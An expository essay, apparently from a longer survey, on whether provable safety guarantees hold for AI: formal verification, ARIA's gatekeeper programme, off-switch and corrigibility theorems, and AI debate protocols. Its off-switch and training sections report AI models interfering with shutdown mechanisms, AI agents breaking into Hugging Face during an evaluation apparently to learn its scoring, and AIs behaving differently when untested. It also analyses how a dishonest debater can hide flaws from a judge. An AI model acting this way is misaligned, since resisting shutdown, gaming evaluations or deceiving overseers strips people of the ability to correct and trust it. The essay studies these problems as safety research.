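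With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives no assurance unless α is below about 0.001, and at such values the agent does very little. At larger values, the limit still held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. These results come from a game whose list of theories included the true one by design and was short enough to go through in full.

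Limiting the risk of each action can also leave the total risk high. Bengio and colleagues note that if each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion that ends the game, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

Their analysis does help with one problem. The theory "the sensor reports harm when harm happens" and the theory "the sensor reports whatever is in its record" make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the record, so earlier evidence can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the system very probably keeps both theories. If the true theory classifies tampering as harm, the system could then avoid even the first instance of it.

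### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says some papers on AI substantially overclaim. Other critics have made related objections, and supporters have answered most of them.

Hatfield-Dodds first objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for today's tools to reason about usefully, and that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact doesn't apply to the real computer. Dalrymple and colleagues don't need a proof about the network itself, since their verifier can check what the AI proposes to do without examining how it arrived at the proposal. The objection does count against part of the 2023 plan, in which Tegmark and Omohundro expected other AI tools to extract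 the algorithms from neural networks and rewrite them, so that powerful AI systems would consist of ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

He also objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent their time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that their approach makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible.

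The first reply is fair, since testing an AI also assumes that the tests resemble its later use, and outsiders can challenge a written assumption more easily than a hidden one. The second is weaker, because an attacker can choose the circumstances and needs only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that holds for every plan the AI might propose. An AI could also understand people well in a form that no proof tool can use.

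The sharpest dispute is about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that synthesis machines should not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics point out that a leading whole-cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

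Supporters answer that a proof wouldn't require simulating a body. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Another suggestion is to check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and to refuse to make the virus if there is a real chance. That would block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss a sequence that codes for a poison.

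These answers seem right, but they change what the proof guarantees. A proof about the permitted list shows that the machine will make only sequences the board has approved. The board's biologists must still judge whether those sequences are harmless, just as they would without a proof. The guarantee is worth having anyway, because it would stop a hacker or a rogue AI from ordering something the board had never approved.

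Critics also point out that engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars against certain programming faults, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash either. Supporters reply that engineers can design a system to be verifiable. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models work.

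Earlier cases provide good evidence for this reply. The seL4 team wrote a kernel small enough to verify, and the designers of the American incentive auction chose rules under which the owner of a single station could not gain by bidding dishonestly, even if the solver was slow. Both teams controlled the system they were proving things about. Designers can simplify a chip, a kernel or a set of auction rules, but they can't control the people who read an AI's answers. The reply therefore works best for machines that have little contact with the public.

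A buyer may also have a flawless proof about a synthesis machine without knowing whether the machine in her laboratory is the one the proof describes. If she uses an AI service over the internet, she can't even inspect the machine it runs on. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it. These would help, but each adds preconditions about the chips and the people who make them. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, lists this problem among the questions that still need work. Ammann also co-wrote the 2024 framework.

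Some critics accepted that AI would help find proofs, but expected it to help little with models and specifications until it was too powerful for the help to matter. The machine-written proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries support their view that AI can help find proofs. But these proofs are about code, so they don't show whether AI can model people, bodies and societies well enough.

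Finally, Hatfield-Dodds thinks people wouldn't keep using AI only as a tool that answers precise questions, because anyone can ask the tool for the best next action, feed the answer to a robot and repeat. Supporters would instead put the checks on the robot and other equipment, so that it refuses unproved commands whoever sends them. This defence doesn't depend on how people use the AI, but it requires the equipment to be everywhere, which brings back the need for the compulsory global standard.

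Much of the disagreement comes from talking about different systems. Supporters usually argue that guarantees are necessary for very capable AI that could deceive people or escape control, but their arguments that guarantees are feasible usually concern grids, supply chains and software. Some of them say the approach doesn't suit chatbots. For an AI that talks freely with the public, a proof that it will do no harm looks structurally unreachable. People want such a system because they can use its answers in ways that nobody planned, and no model of what they might do can cover every possibility and still be precise enough to let useful answers through. This is a judgement about the system's purpose, not a theorem, and a much better science of human behaviour could overturn it. For a controller with a few well-understood outputs, the same five preconditions may well all hold at once.

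### A theorem that says it cannot be done

A year after the framework appeared, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. This seems to rule out provably safe AI, but the result depends on how they define the three terms.

A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

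The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing from the 1930s. It starts with an AI system A that always gives some answer when asked whether a program is sure to stop. A program G queries A about G itself, then runs forever if A answers that G will stop and stops at once if A answers anything else.

If A is safe, it can't output that G will stop, because that output would make G run forever. A therefore outputs something else, and G stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give the correct answer, so it isn't an AGI. Building an improved system that handles G doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that queries the improved system about whether the new program stops.

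The result also holds when the question is whether a program will stop within T steps, so it doesn't depend on programs that run forever. There is always a program for which a short proof gives the answer, but a safe and trusted system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

The result depends on these definitions, and a real system could fail to meet them without that mattering in practice. A system that solves every problem except G and its relatives isn't an AGI by this definition, but it would be extremely useful. People who think A is very probably safe, rather than assuming it is, have strong evidence that G stops but no proof. "Safe" here means that a system makes no false claims about programs, not that it does no harm. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result doesn't rule out looser definitions that might be good enough in practice.

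They loosen one of the definitions so that a system may say a program stops with probability p if the true probability is within 0.25 of p. They prove that for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability but on which the system always declines to answer. So the result doesn't depend only on demanding perfection, though it is still about specially constructed programs.

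The theorem is fairly harmless for a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe. If the gatekeeper can't decide about G, it refuses to run it, and the only loss is a program that someone wrote to defeat the check. The theorem limits how much a safe checker can approve, but it doesn't make the checker approve anything dangerous.

An earlier paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar mathematics to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI avoids unsafe actions. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, observes that many popular accounts took the paper to show that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, it would also have huge implications for the established field of formal verification. Turing's result rules out a method that decides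 correctly about all programs, but engineers can still verify particular programs they have designed to be verifiable and reject the rest.

### ARIA's gatekeepers

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into trying to build such systems. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 framework, directed the programme.

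ARIA's programme had three strands. The first would create a language for writing world models and specifications, along with tools for checking proofs. The second would train AI systems to use the language and tools. The third would deploy an autonomous system with a gatekeeper in a critical physical setting. By showing the benefits of this deployment, ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme was therefore meant to address all five preconditions, including developers' willingness to accept the check.

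In November 2025, ARIA stopped the training strand shortly before choosing teams for its main phase. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that for a year every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to also checking software, hardware and other things.

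ARIA next cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to fast progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. If attackers can get an equally dangerous AI without a gatekeeper, it makes more sense to strengthen what they will attack.

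Nora Ammann then took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, she repeats that AI progress had been faster than expected and adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and unusually good prospects. She cites the HACMS programme's verified drones and helicopter as evidence that the approach can work. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

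A critic might instead take these events as a sign that the physical world proved too hard to model. The programme set out to guarantee the behaviour of AI in physical settings and now concentrates on software, where specifications are easiest to write and the world model can be little more than a description of a processor. The critic could add that ARIA no longer counts on one precondition, that developers will agree to use gatekeepers in time.

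ARIA's documents don't directly support the first inference. None of them says that a world model failed or that a physical application proved impossible. The reasons they give for the change are the speed of AI progress, the spread of dangerous models and the faster feedback that software offers. An organisation has some incentive to attribute a change of course to outside events, but these events did happen, and they would have been good reasons to change even if the modelling had been going well. The second inference is better supported, because it follows almost word for word from the May 2026 plan.

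Some work on physical applications continues. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is working with industrial partners on tools to run them. Ammann's plan lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. It also covers climate models and epidemiology, where Ammann says the aim may have to shift from proving that a model is correct to proving that it is consistent. Smith wrote in 1985 that consistency is what a proof of correctness really shows.

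ARIA's current work is narrower. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical components they could, and others to test them as an adversary would. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to check. Part of the money goes to tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

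## Judging theorems about the incentives of AI systems

VCG's theorem guarantees that honesty is in bidders' own interest, and some theorems give similar guarantees about AI systems. In one, an AI that could disable its off switch does best by leaving it alone. In others, two AI systems debate a question and the honest one wins. If such a theorem applied to a real system, people could rely on that system without understanding how it works inside.

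### Why an uncertain machine would defer

An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes removing this reason by making the AI uncertain about what people want.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's only aim is to benefit her, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

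Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the robot's other options, is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of either alternative, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is above zero and deferring is strictly best.

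Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting yields 6 on average because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q. This is better than acting only if q is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

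### Learning uses up the uncertainty

The robot's gain from deferring shrinks as it becomes surer that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that U is +10 | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Gain | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never better |

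In this example, deferring is better only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same in a somewhat different model.

A useful assistant learns what its user wants, so ordinary use can gradually remove the uncertainty that the theorem requires. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it must choose among. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

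Losing the incentive to defer needn't be harmful. If the robot is 99% sure and its confidence is justified, a human who errs more than 1% of the time is better off letting it act. But then the off switch no longer protects her if the robot's beliefs are wrong.

The human's answer must also reach the robot correctly. In an example adapted from Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice. By Rob's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that this assumes Rob never mishears her. If Rob confuses yes and no with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so booking without asking is better once e exceeds about 1.2%.

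Neth also questions whether an AI would always value learning. The argument for deference resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem assumes that she maximises expected utility and is certain that she will update her beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is NP-hard, and a sophisticated AI would know that it might sometimes fail. Any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may also refuse it, because information can mislead. Many people would want an AI to have this kind of caution, so they may have to choose between it and the guarantee. These results show that an AI could refuse free information, but not that it would do so often.

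### When the designers make a mistake

The theorem also assumes that the robot assigns some probability to the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

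The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect a loss on average, whatever instructions she gives.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty AI calculates that the risky action is good in every case, so it treats an order to stop as the human's mistake. If its beliefs were inaccurate but still gave substantial weight to the possibility of −50, the order would be evidence for that possibility, and the AI would have a reason to obey. The guarantee fails when the truth is missing from the AI's list of possibilities. Bengio and colleagues' method of weighing many theories has the same weakness.

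Carey then considers an AI with a built-in rule to shut down when told to. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. This works only while the AI can't avoid the point at which the command takes effect. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't fix this. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed AI shuts down and does no work. If the reward only matches what the AI expects to earn by continuing, any small advantage is enough to make the AI avoid the button.

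People want an off switch for when other safeguards fail. The theorem guarantees one only if the designers got the AI's beliefs and goals roughly right, which is when they need it least. The guarantee is therefore structurally unreachable as a backstop against a badly mistaken model of human values, much like the guarantee for a controller with noiseless sensors. The off-switch guarantee could still help with everyday uncertainty, such as whether Alice would like a hotel. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small verified module rather than on everything the AI believes.

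### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has obtained some code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

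| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the same policy yields an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A perfectly rational user and a perfectly loyal AI therefore do best if the AI sometimes acts without asking.

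The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. If she can see the whole number, the AI should ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

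An AI that could tell the user everything it had observed could always defer to her, but a limited channel can also reduce deference. The guarantee therefore gets harder to use as the AI knows more than its overseers, which is the situation that worries people most. Bypassing the user doesn't harm her in these examples, because it raises her payoff. But someone who sees an AI disable its off switch can't easily tell whether it is a loyal assistant with private information or a faulty one like Carey's.

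Other theorems about shutdown start from different preconditions. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt list four conditions that together ensure that an AI of this type shuts down when it should. Two of these are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what she has observed. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward can produce all five standard properties of a correctable agent across a class of problems in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. The agent then doesn't need to be uncertain about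 human preferences, but developers would have to train a system that keeps to that order.

### Debate between two AI systems

The off-switch game assumes that a human can judge the robot's proposal, which may be impossible if the proposal is a million lines of code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggest training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, with one side's gain being the other's loss. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the best strategy is to tell the truth.

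Their theorem replaces the human judge with a simple program that runs in polynomial time. Without a debate, this judge can check an answer only if somebody supplies evidence that is quick to verify. With a debate of polynomial length and optimal play on both sides, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses the fact that every such question can be restated as whether Alice can choose her moves in a game so that, however Bob replies, the judge decides for her.

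Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are below 500. If she correctly answers 95, she implies that there are 74 between 500 and 1,000. There are only 73, so Bob challenges that half. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

About 330 rounds would be enough to settle a debate over how many primes have up to 100 digits. But Bob has to know the true counts to challenge the right half in each round, and computing them would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. Assuming optimal play can therefore mean assuming that a debater can do a computation of that size. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and they treat the claim that lies are harder to make than to refute as something to test.

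VCG's theorem is stronger in one respect. Bidding honestly is a bidder's best choice even if the others bid foolishly, whereas honesty wins a debate only if the honest side is good enough to expose a lie.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In a 2020 post, which BlueDot Narrated later recorded as *Debate Update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described their tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no solution to this problem.

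For example, suppose Alice claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false. But to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method does this in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably choose a range that Alice is right about, and lose.

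*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The judge examines only the one step that Bob points to. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The protocol also covers matters of opinion. Suppose Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a clear flaw in its method. She predicts that 75% of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, raters judge whether the flaw is there, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

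If small changes in the raters' probabilities have only small effects on the conclusion, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it may still be large. The published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when a change in those probabilities can change the probability of the final answer by no more than the same amount. Constants in proofs are often much larger than needed in practice, but with one this large, the theorem is still far from a training procedure.

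The protocol requires debaters that can predict human judgements very accurately. It allows for judges whose answers vary at random, but its analysis leaves open what happens when judges are consistently wrong about some questions. The protocol also can't handle reasoning too long for anyone to write out in checkable form.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) again let the debaters skip most of the argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to choose a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she has hidden one false part among 100 and neither of them can find it, Bob gives each part a 99% chance. Whichever part Alice chooses, it is very probably true and his estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she earns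 almost nothing.

Bob can do this with not much more effort than Alice if each stage has few parts. His effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts, so each extra part multiplies that factor by eight, and ten parts make it about a billion.

To win, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every question into which her argument divides, and the argument must be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the majority verdict stays the same even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A long calculation is much less stable, because one wrong step ruins it. If Alice defends a million-step calculation by repeatedly cutting it in half, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of only about one in two million.

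The three protocols therefore need different things:

| Protocol | What the honest side needs | Which arguments it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Optimal play, however much computing that takes | Any question in PSPACE |
| 2023 | Accurate predictions of human judgement | Those that a person could check in full, given enough time |
| 2025 | For the prover, an answer to every part; for the estimator, somewhat more computing than the prover | Those that survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts |

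When Alice's argument is unstable, the 2025 protocol rejects it even if it is true. This protects the judge but also blocks some useful work, as such protections usually do.

An earlier version of the 2025 paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now measure changes in the probability of each part on its own, whereas the first version used conditional probabilities.

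### Experiments with debate

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two AI systems argued for different digits by revealing pixels to it. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

This was an easy setting for honesty, because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, whereas a lawyer or a language model can misdescribe the evidence. Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, these experiments give some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard question sets.

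Barnes and Christiano's tests with people are probably the more important evidence, because their debaters looked for ways to win dishonestly and found one. The theorems are about play after training has found the best dishonest strategies, so a debate between models that haven't learned those strategies may make honesty look stronger than it is.

### What training would have to deliver

All these theorems assume an agent with a known objective. Developers can't simply write an objective into a language model. They train it on examples and rewards and then study what it does.

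Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, is unusually open about how much this matters. He considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, and being helpful as its second-best option. Developers would keep it in a weak software enclosure with an off button just outside, so that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would break out and press the button. He shows informally that nobody would then ever create a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

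- Before an AI has any dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set is enough to break out.
- Developers test an AI with abilities in between before they build a stronger one.
- That AI breaks out and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and explains how each could fail. The third depends on training, which may produce an AI that appears to pursue the right goal whenever its developers check but pursues a different one elsewhere.

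The off-switch theorem assumes an AI that cares about what the human wants and treats her use of the switch as evidence about it. Debate requires systems that try to win under the rules. An AI that sought only reward might meet debate's requirement during training, but it would not have the same reason to respect an off switch, because a shutdown would end its reward without giving it any information it cared about. Even in debate, such an AI might prefer to influence the scoring directly if it found a way, and the theorems don't include that among its possible moves.

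The recent behaviour of AI models gives some reason to doubt that they meet the off-switch theorem's preconditions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. If a model resists a shutdown that a competent human wants, at least one of the preconditions is false for that model. The tests don't show which one. The model may have been too sure of its task, had a different goal, or not been maximising anything. The 2026 paper also warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

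In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. METR, an evaluation organisation that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. That motive is at least consistent with seeking reward, and it fits poorly with theorems that assume each agent keeps the objective its designer chose. We can't tell from one incident how common such motives are.

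Training in a simplified world can come closer to meeting the assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an assistant in the computer game Minecraft that learned to help a user without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the user had. Developers can therefore train an AI to act under large-scale uncertainty about a person's goal. In a game, however, they can define the possible goals themselves and make sure the true one is included.

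Prover-estimator debate has a practical advantage here. If training reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes, developers can use the prover's average reward to check whether it is answering correctly. The guarantee applies to all but a small share of the training questions, so it doesn't cover new kinds of question, or a rare one on which a wrong answer would be disastrous.

The off-switch theorem has no comparable measure. Levine asks mathematicians for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure in a real AI system. Without them, developers can see that a model accepts shutdown in their tests, but they cannot tell whether it does so because it is uncertain about what people want. A model that accepts shutdown for another reason, such as having learned that testers reward doing so, may behave differently when nobody is testing.

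## Choosing a guarantee that a deployed system can meet

When a precondition turns out to be false, the people responsible for a system can change the system so that the precondition holds, use the system only where it holds, check the precondition while the system runs, accept a weaker conclusion, or keep the theorem only as a benchmark. Most projects combine several of these.

### Five ways to respond

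If designers change the system to meet the theorem's preconditions, the original theorem applies in full. The seL4 team did this by writing a kernel small enough to verify. This approach works best when the precondition describes something the designers control. A seller can check bidders' identities, for example, but she can't stop one company's estimate of a licence's value from depending on what its rivals know. The change can also reduce the system's usefulness too much, as it did for the overcautious hospital robot.

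Narrowing the domain is usually easier. VCG works well for ad slots, and the FCC plans to use something close to it for frequency positions but not for the main sale. ARIA similarly narrowed its aim when it moved from physical systems to software. But a seller who limits VCG to goods that are substitutes excludes the sales for which she wanted package bids. Users may also forget the limits and, for example, run a "verified" library on a processor that the proof doesn't cover.

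If a precondition holds most of the time, engineers can check it during operation and switch to something safer when it fails. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a service robot that takes its plans from a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. A separate layer of software compares the robot's surroundings with the conditions engineers certified it for. The software blocks the visit to room 15, which is closed for a medical procedure, and limits the robot's speed in the corridor to room 12 because it is dim.

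A monitor can check only what it can observe, and bidders' budgets and true values are usually hidden. It also has to act early enough to prevent a violation. Ciliberto and colleagues calculate the necessary margin for an AI agent that rents cloud computers. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the running jobs cost €60 an hour, and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. The control software must begin stopping them by the time the bill reaches €990. If it checks every 5 minutes, it must begin stopping them at any check where the bill is above €985.

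People can also accept a weaker conclusion, as regulators did when they chose core-selecting payments. Bensalem and colleagues would have each of three safety layers work with a stated probability instead of with certainty. If each layer works 99% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all three work about 97% of the time. For a robot that carries out 100 plans a day, that could mean three failures a day. Engineers also have to estimate each layer's probability, which Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem because the events in an agent's history are not independent.

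Finally, a theorem can provide a useful benchmark even for people who never rely on its protection. For example, VCG's revenue is the lowest that the auction Google used for search ads can produce in a stable outcome. The danger is describing the product as if it had the benchmark's properties, as Google's advertising materials appear to have done.

### Why nearly all the preconditions may not be enough

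In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best, which concerns an economy that reaches its best state only when several conditions all hold. They showed that if one condition can't hold, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy, and meeting one more of them can make people worse off. For an engineer who can't meet all ten preconditions of a guarantee, meeting nine may likewise be no better than meeting eight.

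*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's illustration of the theory. One industry is competitive, another is a monopoly that nobody can change, and the government regulates the price in a third. The government should generally set that price above the cost of producing one more unit, whereas it should set the price equal to that cost if there were no monopoly. Lancaster wrote his proof quickly and it was published with errors, so both authors later reprinted a corrected version.

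*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives a numerical example with three goods, X, Y and Z, which cost the same to make and which people value equally. Ideally, none of them would be taxed. But if the government can't remove a 100% tax on Y and can't tax X, then removing a tax of up to 61% on Z lowers welfare.

The size of the effect depends on how people value each good. The losses below are relative to an untaxed economy. They assume that the benefit from a good is the cube root of the amount consumed, which reproduces Lipsey's figures, and that the government hands the tax revenue back.

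| Tax on Z | Loss, as a share of the economy's resources |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| 26% | 5.4% |
| 61% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 8.4% |

The tax on Y makes people buy too little Y compared with X and Z. A tax on Z moves some of their spending from Z back to Y, which helps, and some to X, which hurts. Each increase in the tax on Z helps more than it hurts until the tax reaches 26%. In this example, the best tax on Z saves less than 1% of resources.

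The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that officials who don't know whether to set a tax above or below the ideal rule should follow the rule. In his model, a move in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal move in the right direction does good. Lipsey replies that this argument instead favours leaving the tax where it is. He adds that it assumes the damage grows faster and faster as a tax rises. This can't always be true, because even an enormous tax on peanuts could not reduce a country's welfare to zero.

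Lipsey and Lancaster's result concerns the conditions for an ideal economy, so it doesn't automatically apply to the preconditions of a safety theorem. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the mathematics extends to many subjects outside economics. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, questions whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that getting as close as possible to an ideal isn't best. For an engineer, the theory is best taken as a warning to work out what each improvement does while the other preconditions are still unmet. In American spectrum auctions, for example, publishing every bid made it easier to check the auctioneer, but it also let companies threaten one another, because the same few kept meeting in different markets.

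### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Some guarantees weaken only slightly when a precondition is slightly false. Suppose a seller has enough identical items for half the bidders and charges every winner the lowest winning bid. Each bidder wants one item, and their values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Bidding honestly is not a dominant strategy, because a winner who knew the other bids could reduce the price by lowering her own bid to just above the highest losing bid. This would save her about $9 on average with 10 bidders, but only 10 cents with 1,000.

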